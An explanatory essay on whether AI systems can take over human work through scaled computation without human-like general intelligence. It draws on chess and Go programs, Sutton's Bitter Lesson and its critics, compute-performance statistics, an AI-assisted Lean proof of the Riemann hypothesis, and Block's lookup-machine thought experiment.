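# Brute-force scaling versus architectural insight: must machines match human intelligence in kind to do human work?

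## The question, the terms and the argument in five steps

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have two main ways to make a machine more capable. One is brute-force scaling, which means giving an unchanged general method more computation, more data or a longer search. The other is architectural insight, a new idea about how a system represents a problem, learns or searches that improves what it does with the same computation. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known case for scale, Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to exploit ever cheaper computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". Researchers who wrote their own understanding of chess or speech into a program gained an early advantage, then lost it to simpler programs that searched or learned on a larger scale. Sutton's objection is to hand-written knowledge rather than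 to new ideas in general. He recommends building "meta-methods" with which a machine can make its own discoveries, and a good meta-method is itself an architectural insight.

Computers already do many things well in ways that no person would or could. If more computation keeps adding to these, machines might come to do most human work without ever learning or coping with novelty as people do. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defended a strong version of this claim on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. They argued that even if research on new algorithms stalls, and models stay "spiky" (very good at some things, poor at others) and lack general intelligence, companies could still automate white-collar work within about five years, because data on each job is easy enough to collect and the salaries at stake far exceed the cost of collecting it. Bricken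 thought this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Whether they are right depends on some technical facts and, to a surprising degree, on how the terms are defined.

### How the machines work

Almost all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, combines them and passes a result to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network that handles images, where the first layers might detect edges and deeper layers combine the edges into faces. Every connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a parameter or weight. The online publication Transformer describes parameters as "numerical knobs" in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A large language model (LLM), a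 network that reads and writes text, can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

During training, an algorithm sets the network's parameters. The network produces an output, and the algorithm measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a question or do a job. In today's LLMs the parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so a model can use what a person tells it in a conversation without learning anything lasting from it.

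The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, and inference compute is the number the model uses when it answers or acts. These amounts vary widely. An early program for reading characters needed about a million operations per character, a figure that *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses as an anchor. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the summary of the Safety Report on the blog Inside Privacy. At twenty characters a second, the character reader would take about 160 billion years to perform that many operations.

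An LLM goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed it a huge amount of text and it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning follows and works by trial and error. The model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers call the practice settings environments or "gyms". They have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which improves results on hard problems but uses more computation at inference.

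### Where a capability comes from and how far it reaches

Arguments about whether a capability came from more computation or from a better idea often turn into arguments about generality, which is the separate question of how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Morris and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale of levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their narrow systems handle one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while their general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" class between the two, for systems that manage a diverse set of tasks across several domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason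 Gabriel object to the two-way split and replace it with five degrees of generality.

Origin and reach vary independently, and each combination has an example, though one of the four is still hypothetical.

| | Narrow | Broad or general |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly scale** | Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by massive search | Today's large language models |
| **Mainly insight** | AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes | A hypothetical machine that learns as quickly as a child |

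"Mainly" is needed because pure cases are rare. LLMs depend on the transformer, a 2017 network design that helps a model pick out the most relevant parts of its input. Google DeepMind notes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the Go program AlphaGo needed new algorithms as well as far more computation than Deep Blue had. Data also makes the distinction less clear, because using more text is scaling, but a better method of filtering it is closer to an idea.

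The columns are also open to dispute. The table refers to an earlier AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. The Safety Report counts a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many problems about molecules. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, would move the LLMs to a different column. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls OpenAI's GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot do the job of his video editor. GPT-6 plainly handles more tasks than Deep Blue, but Patel's complaint is about what happens when a task falls outside the range that training covered.

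Scaling might also produce the quick learner in the last cell. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that a scaled-up LLM could invent a method of continual learning "because it's a researcher", though Marblestone does not expect this soon. Patel (2026) does, arguing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that narrow skill at AI research could, within a few years, produce systems as good as the best experts in every field. This differs from the claim Douglas and Bricken defended, because Patel's narrow system builds a general learner that then does the work, while on their account no general learner need ever exist.

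A careless definition of general intelligence can settle the question by accident. Morris and colleagues consider only what a system can do, not how it does it. By that definition, a machine that did every job would be generally intelligent, so substitution without general intelligence would be a contradiction. François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, so a machine could do every job and still score poorly. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, puts such definitions in separate families even when both use the term "human-level". The question stays open if general intelligence means competence over a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about the level of a capable person. A machine without it could still do general human work, provided someone could train it in advance on nearly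 everything the work requires.

### What it would mean to substitute for human work

Substitution happens when a machine does work in place of a person rather than helping the person do it. It can be as small as a single task. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) offers a usable test: the output must satisfy a supervisor, client or regulator as a competent worker's would, and nobody should have to redo it. A brief check by a person is allowed, since most workers' output gets one, but a draft that somebody must substantially revise fails the test.

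Replacing a whole job requires more. A machine could pass this test on nine-tenths of a bookkeeper's tasks and leave the bookkeeper employed to do the rest. Studies differ in whether they assess jobs or tasks, and this affects their results. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked in 2017 whether machines could take over entire occupations, while other researchers have rated tasks one by one and then combined the ratings.

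The most demanding meaning is that machines could do nearly all jobs at competitive cost. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could perform in principle from the share that firms hand over to it after considering cost, profit and the difficulty of changing. For example, a machine that can do a lawyer's work but costs twice the lawyer's fee would replace very few lawyers.

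People also disagree about how much "nearly all" leaves out. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel set the bar at completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he asked two other forecasters about a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on like a remote employee. Tamay Besiroglu replied that the answer depended on whether the AI must do everything a remote worker can or only most things, while Ege Erdil meant everything.

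Such choices can move a forecast by decades. In expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Those forecasts predate the advances of 2026, and Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that in November Erdil's own median for full automation was 2040. The 69-year gap is still instructive because the two questions sound so alike.

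Most of the debate is about work a person can do at a computer. Douglas expects robots to come later, mainly because there is no record of human movement comparable to the code on the internet.

### The five premises and what their critics believe

The case for substitution without human-level general intelligence can now take the form of an argument.

1. A machine can do a task to a human standard by an unhuman process.
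2. More computation given to general methods raises task performance predictably.
3. Computation is growing fast enough, at bearable cost, to reach the human standard on most work tasks.
4. Training on many tasks can cover new and changing tasks, without human-like learning.
5. Competence at the tasks adds up to doing the jobs.

The claim that machines can automate one task requires only premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 extend the claim to most tasks that people do now, and premises 4 and 5 extend it to jobs, whose tasks change and depend on one another. Extending it to nearly all jobs at competitive cost requires every premise to hold in a strong form, and the cost has to include inference and gathering training data.

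Someone who denies premise 1 thinks that a method unlike human thinking will match people on the cases testers thought to try, but fail on others where a person's understanding would still apply. In Sutton's account, the chess researchers whom Deep Blue embarrassed made roughly this objection when they protested that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind and co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, makes a similar argument about invention. Cao compares an LLM to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some small holes. On this view, truly new ideas require a system that can revise its own concepts.

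Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, rejects premise 2. Marcus (2025) describes about half a trillion dollars of investment in the idea that more data and more chips would lead to AGI, which Marcus had always thought "unlikely to succeed". A critic of this sort can accept that scaling smoothly improves something, such as accuracy in predicting text, and still doubt that this improvement turns into competence at work. Patel's doubt in December 2025 was narrower. Pretraining had shown a clean trend across many orders of magnitude of computation, but reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers had no well-fitted public trend, so Patel saw no reason to extend confidence in pretraining to reinforcement learning.

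Someone can accept the trend in full and still reject premise 3, because predictable progress can be ruinously expensive. If each equal step in performance takes ten times the computation of the last, money, electricity or data may run out before the machine reaches the human standard. An Econlib article on the bitter lesson in 2026 points to energy costs and limited data, and concludes that much better AI will need "algorithmic cleverness" as well as force. This objection gives architectural insight a role, but it doesn't require the machine to be any more human, since an idea that only cut the cost of computation would answer it.

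Douglas and Bricken's case depends mostly on premise 4, and the start-up Mechanize has based its business plan on it. In the announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, the company proposes to simulate workplaces in which AI agents learn useful skills by reinforcement learning, and it compares the potential market to the roughly $60 trillion paid in wages worldwide each year. Patel replies that no predefined set of skills is enough for even one job, because each working day involves a hundred small tasks that need judgement and context learned on the job, and these tasks change from day to day. On this view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for each task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) supports this doubt by reporting Chollet's position that enough training data can produce skill without any capacity for general reasoning.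 The most practical version of the objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes that objection seriously but rejects it, predicting that data shortages will slow progress without stopping its acceleration.

Critics of premise 5 fall into two camps that disagree with each other. One expects jobs to contain bottleneck tasks, which limit total output however well a machine does the rest, and which keep a person in place. The other expects the economy to adopt AI slowly. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* compares AI with electricity, which people use only through appliances that had to be invented and then gradually adopted. Patel calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope". Using a comparison from the writer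 Steven Byrnes, Patel observes that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy at once, and argues that firms would take on a truly human-like AI more easily than they hire a person. Patel therefore treats disappointing sales figures as evidence that the machines cannot yet learn on the job, which is a failure of premise 4. If the comparison with electricity is right, the same figures may show only that premise 5 takes a long time to come true.

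## Brute force and insight in chess, Go and mathematics

### Shannon's two kinds of chess program

Board games gave computer scientists an early chance to compare brute force with insight, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Before any computer had played a full game of chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) worked out how a general-purpose computer could play in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Shannon described two kinds of program that share most of their parts but differ in how they choose what to search.

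Either program looks ahead by building a game tree, which branches into its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each of them, and so on. The program scores the position at the tip of each branch with a formula called an evaluation function. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program then works backwards from the tips. Suppose White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move worth +1. This procedure is called minimax because White takes the maximum of the minimums that Black can force.

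A type A program searches every line to a fixed depth and evaluates the positions it reaches. This is brute force, since a faster machine can search deeper with no change of design. A type B program explores only the moves that look promising. It also follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position settles, because a count of the pieces means little halfway through an exchange of queens.

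The trouble with type A is that the tree grows so fast. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side leads to 30 × 30, or roughly 10³, positions. Each further move by both sides multiplies the total by roughly 10³. The table shows how long a full search would take at a million positions a second, which Shannon considered very optimistic, and at the 200 million a second that Deep Blue reached.

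| Moves by each side | Positions | At 1 million a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second | 0.005 seconds |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 days | 83 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 58 days |
| 40 (a typical game) | 10¹²⁰ | over 10¹⁰⁰ years | over 10¹⁰⁰ years |

A machine 200 times faster cannot search even one more move by each side in the same time. Shannon concluded that a type A program would be slow and weak. Human masters work very differently. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud, one player, whom Shannon cites, considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon preferred type B, although even that seemed to him to rely too much on "brute force" and to play like a beginner with tremendous energy. He thought that, instead of imitating a human player, the program should use a strategy "matched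 to the capacities and weakness of the computer", which is fast and accurate but weak in analysis.

Programmers shared Shannon's preference for about two decades. The timeline in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) reports that most or all chess programs were type B until Slate and Atkin revised their overly complicated program for the 1973 computer championship and returned to type A. Their Chess 4.0 won, and others began to switch. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page attributes the change to greater processing power and more efficient algorithms for exhaustive search. A selective program also risked discarding a strong move that looked bad at first.

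The best known of those algorithms is alpha–beta pruning, and White's three moves show how it works. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees +1, it examines the next and finds that one of Black's replies leads to −7. It can reject that move without examining Black's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. The program still chooses the same move that a full search would. If it examines the best moves first, the number of positions it must search falls to roughly the square root of the full total, so the same machine can search about twice as many moves ahead. Alpha–beta pruning is therefore an architectural insight, and exhaustive search would not have beaten the selective programs without it.

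### Deep Blue and Hofstadter's prediction

Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 custom chess chips in each. In three minutes, about the average time for a move in a serious game, it could examine about 36 billion positions. That would be enough to look ahead about three and a half moves by each side without pruning, or about seven with perfect pruning.

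Speed was central to the plan. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes the Deep Blue team's rule of thumb that a machine ten times faster gains about 200 points. Deep Thought, an earlier machine from members of the same team, had examined about 700,000 positions a second. By the team's rule, the nearly 300-fold increase in speed from Deep Thought to Deep Blue should have added about 490 points.

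Yet Deep Blue also contained much human knowledge. Its designers tried to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip, and added others to address known weaknesses of computer players. This makes it an awkward example for Sutton, who describes the winning approach as a simpler one based on search. Search gave the machine most of its advantage over a person, but it relied on a handmade evaluation to tell good positions from bad.

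Programmers later developed ideas that could have replaced much of the computing power of Deep Blue's 480 chips. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, restricted to a single personal computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level.

In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could not have talked about poetry, refuted the prediction. Hofstadter's reasoning was plausible because people playing top-level chess draw on perception, memory and judgement that they also use for much else. But that does not mean a machine needs the same faculties to get the same results.

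Hofstadter conceded in 1996, during Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, that a machine could bypass deep thinking at chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Nearly half a century earlier, Shannon had argued that a successful chess program would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking, as Hofstadter later did.

Deep Blue shows that premise 1 of the argument holds for chess, since a machine can reach and pass the human standard by a process unlike human thinking. It is less obvious how far this result extends. Shannon chose chess partly because its rules sharply define both the legal moves and the goal, and few office tasks are defined that sharply.

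### AlphaZero and learned judgement

Brute-force search worked less well in Go, and machines took another two decades to beat the best players. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Programmers also had no good evaluation function for Go, where the value of a stone can depend on the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, which gave it 7,500 times the computing power. But early in a game of Go, an exhaustive search has to cover about 130,000 times as many positions to look one more move ahead for each side, so even this increase would not have been enough. The extra computing power helped only because DeepMind had found a better way to use it.

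AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules, with a separate network for each game. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Shannon's type B program also needed one function to select moves worth exploring and another to evaluate positions, but Shannon expected a person to write both. AlphaZero's search concentrates on moves to which the network gives high probabilities, then shifts towards those that turn out better. The program plays against itself, and the training algorithm adjusts the network towards the moves that the search explored most and the results of the games. As the network improves, the search improves too and supplies better examples for training.

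DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. This looks more like a victory of insight over force when measured by positions examined than by computation. AlphaZero needs far more arithmetic than Stockfish to evaluate each position, and much of the computation had moved from inference to training, where DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games from which AlphaZero learned.

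The underlying idea was also old. In 1950 Shannon considered a program that would change its evaluation formula according to the results of its games, but he judged the methods known at the time impractical. Between then and AlphaZero, researchers developed deep neural networks and better forms of search, and computers became fast enough to play millions of practice games. None of these advances would have been enough alone, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

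AlphaZero's selectivity makes it look a little more human than Deep Blue, but the resemblance is slight. In three minutes it still searches more than ten million positions, whereas de Groot's master considered 44. In 2020 Stockfish's developers also adopted a neural network, adding a small one to evaluate positions while keeping a very fast search. In 2021 Stockfish was the top-rated program, 665 points above the highest rating any human player has reached.

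### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Sutton builds a general argument on cases like these. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a researcher planning a project of a few years treats the available computation as fixed. On that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to add knowledge, which explains why hand-written knowledge has an early advantage. In the long run, Sutton argues, the gains from such knowledge level off and it even holds back progress, until other researchers make a breakthrough by scaling up search and learning instead.

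Speech recognition fits this pattern. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation, and the whole field gradually adopted statistical methods. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from examples have since replaced them.

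Chess supports the plateau less clearly. Hand-written rules for choosing moves lost to exhaustive search in the 1970s, but hand-written evaluation lasted in Stockfish until 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue's victory. Sutton allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but says they tend to in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and because hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer make good use of a faster machine. Slate and Atkin's overcomplicated program is an example of the second problem. Deep Blue is a counterexample, because its designers built its evaluation function into hardware that kept the search fast.

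Search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can improve without limit as computation grows, are also ideas, and people had to discover the versions that work. In Sutton's account of Go, efforts to use human knowledge proved irrelevant "once search was applied effectively at scale", and researchers needed decades to learn how to apply it effectively. Read this way, the essay advises researchers to look for ideas that become more valuable as computers get faster.

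Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied within a week in an essay titled *A Better Lesson*. Brooks mainly argues that people were still supplying knowledge, but now through the design of the network. The main example is convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so a network that has learned to recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. The network does not learn this from data, because a person who knows that objects stay the same when they move has built it in. Brooks also objects to the enormous data sets and the electricity that such methods require.

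Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few ideas still used in modern vision systems, so he and Brooks agree on the facts but disagree about their importance. Later evidence favours Sutton on this example. In 2020 researchers at Google found that transformer networks, which have much less built-in knowledge of images, could match convolutional ones if trained on enough pictures. Convolutional networks still did better on smaller data sets, as Sutton would expect of built-in knowledge. Brooks's wider point still holds, because people designed the transformer too.

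In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings of the lesson that people often conflate. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The record of chess, speech and vision supports the soft reading but does not establish the hard one. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each needed ideas as well as scale, and a historical pattern may not continue in a different kind of field.

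Rogers thinks that language is such a field. LLMs contain few hand-written rules of grammar, but they learn from text written by people, which is full of human knowledge. That knowledge now comes from everybody else instead of the researchers, which is the loophole in the title. Sutton accepts part of this. In a September 2025 podcast interview that Rogers quotes, he called LLMs a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

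Rogers thinks the comparison with games is misleading because AlphaZero could produce as much experience as it needed by playing itself, and the rules determined who had won. Nobody can generate facts about the world in the same way. A developer can have a model write thousands of summaries to teach it what a summary looks like, but the facts in them still have to come from people. Rogers adds that models cover common patterns well and rare ones badly, and perform worse on material unlike their training data.

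This objection is strong for language in general but weaker for subjects with an automatic check. A computer can test a mathematical proof or code almost as reliably as the rules of chess decide a game. In such subjects a model can practise on problems that no person has solved and have its answers checked. Rogers's argument still applies to the large part of office work that only another person can judge.

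### How much improvement computation explains

Thompson and colleagues also approached the question of credit statistically, using detailed records from five fields to compare the performance of successive systems with the computing power each had used. They chose chess and Go as the traditional tests of machine skill, and weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration for their economic importance. The chess record runs from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship. It uses matches against people up to 2006 and matches between computers after that, because the programs had by then become superhuman.

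| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Weather prediction | Error in three-day temperature forecast | One-third of a degree |
| Protein folding | Match to the real molecule, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |

The figure for BP allows for drilling getting harder as the easy wells run out, a loss of about 14 percentage points a year at constant computation. Other oil companies gained quite different amounts, perhaps because of differences in geology.

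All five fields show the same relationship, in which performance rises by a fixed amount each time computation is multiplied by ten:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

Here *a* is a starting level and *b* is the gain in the table. Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by a constant factor. By the formula above, a chess program needs ten times the computation for each gain of 242 points, so three more gains require 1,000 times the computation. Such increases were affordable while chips became exponentially cheaper, but Thompson and colleagues warn that progress will slow in many fields if that trend ends. Researchers have found that language models need similarly steep increases in computation.

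Computation statistically explains between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance in each of the five fields. In chess it explains 88%, which leaves 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. A rough calculation from the trends gives a similar share. The computation that chess programs used grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, and at 242 points per power of ten, that accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained in an average year.

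The 12% figure probably understates how much ideas contributed to progress in chess. Computation and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other. A single personal computer could have matched Kasparov if it had run modern software, which suggests that algorithms contributed far more than 12%. Computation clearly has a large effect of its own, since old programs play much better on modern hardware. The two also depend on each other, because nobody would have paid for Deep Blue's chips if the search had been too inefficient to benefit from them.

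The chess analysis is also limited because it relates playing strength to the number of positions a program examines. A program that examines few positions but spends more computation on each will seem to play well with very little computation. Thompson and colleagues mention AlphaZero as such an exception, and it is also the clearest case of a new idea changing what computation could achieve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

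On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the accuracy of a smooth formula that estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*. It amounts to the claim that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that forecasts on a public site put the solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

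Checking cases one by one, the simplest kind of brute force, could never have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which in its usual form describes an infinite set of numbers, the zeros of the zeta function. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but more checks would have added confidence without providing a proof. By contrast, mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem about maps in 1976 by reducing it to a finite list of more than a thousand cases, which a computer then checked.

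Even so, the proof looked like the product of brute force. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check run at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and finished the next day with no errors. The theorems include the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a wider family of functions.

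Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds tools, many of them parts of established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. Volunteers tried to delete unused code but could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed that the shorter proof establishes exactly the same theorems.

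The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which is good evidence that its original length came from how Claude and Alpöge wrote it and not from the argument itself. A proof that worked by checking a huge number of cases would have been much harder to compress. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That is long but not beyond human scale. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, though readers soon found problems in it.

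Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives some idea of what is new. The proof descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of points *N* on a curve, a mathematician constructs a function of degree *D* that is zero *m* times over at each point. A function of degree *D* can have at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions, so *N* × *m* cannot exceed *D*, and *N* is at most *D*/*m*. The repetition, or multiplicity, makes the limit tight. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because multiplicity depends on derivatives and a whole number has no derivative in the ordinary sense.

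The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has √*X* links. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain this long and expects the length to astonish other mathematicians. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method both existed already. The proof is new because it connects them and uses such a long chain, and many human discoveries are new in the same way.

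Other mathematicians have been more cautious about the ideas than about the result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the early reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and Terence Tao, on a first look, saw in it much of two large modern fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected extracting the ideas to take years. An expert who wrote to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column found Alpöge's outline so baffling that the check in Lean was "the only reason to take this seriously".

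Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements, which the Lean code proves but the guide does not yet. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. People don't normally learn a result this way, but we can infer little from that about how much insight went into the search.

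Human knowledge contributed through the literature on which Claude trained and through Alpöge's direction. The literature supplied the fifty years of number theory, as we would expect from Rogers's argument, and the checker in Lean supplied feedback as certain as what AlphaZero got from the rules of chess. According to the announcement, Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. Alpöge chose a simpler setting where two ideas already combined well and guided the search to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later stages, so Alpöge can't have done those stages and left only the details to Claude.

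According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. If so, it is better evidence of what a strong mathematician and a strong model can do together than of models' ability to replace mathematicians. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October are more relevant to replacement, because most of them, according to the Quanta report that Torres summarises, came from a single prompt.

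## Whether the same result needs the same kind of process

Chess, Go and formal mathematics have automatic checks, so nobody has to understand how the machine reached its result. Most work has no such checks. A manager who can't check everything a colleague does relies partly on knowing roughly how the colleague thinks, and can't do the same with a machine that works differently. Whether premise 1 holds outside games therefore depends on how much a machine must resemble a person to do a person's task, and "resemble" could mean at least four things.

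### Four ways to match a person

| What the machine shares with a person | Example: adding a column of figures | Does substitution need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on tested cases | Gets the totals in the test right | Yes, but it is not enough |
| Outputs over all relevant cases | Gets the total right for any column the job brings | Yes |
| Internal procedure | Adds digit by digit and carries | No |
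| Way of learning | Learned from a teacher and a few dozen exercises | Only if the work changes faster than anyone can retrain the machine |

Strictly, a machine matches human intelligence in kind only if it uses the same procedure or learns in the same way, and Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns only learning. An employer mainly needs the right outputs in the cases the job will present, including the rare ones. The machine may make mistakes as long as they are no more frequent or serious than a competent worker's.

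Addition is a precedent for machines doing human work by a different process. Well into the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who calculated by hand for observatories, insurers and engineers. Electronic machines took over the whole job, although they add in binary. Users could trust them because addition, unlike almost any other job, allows a proof of correctness. An engineer can prove that an adding circuit gives the right total for every pair of numbers it accepts.

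### Block's machine and Searle's room

The best-known thought experiments about process had a different purpose. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block set out to refute a definition of intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This definition refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

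Block imagined programmers who write down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, as long as one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues in this way. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

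Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he does not require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. Calling them unintelligent, he writes, would be "crude human chauvinism". He rules out only certain processes, such as looking up a recorded reply.

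The list would be impossibly long. Take an exchange of only 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible exchanges is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Even without nonsense, the list of conversations stored by Block's machine would have more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a 100-word conversation, the list would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Block also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, but fifty words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. He estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities for an hour's conversation, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each.

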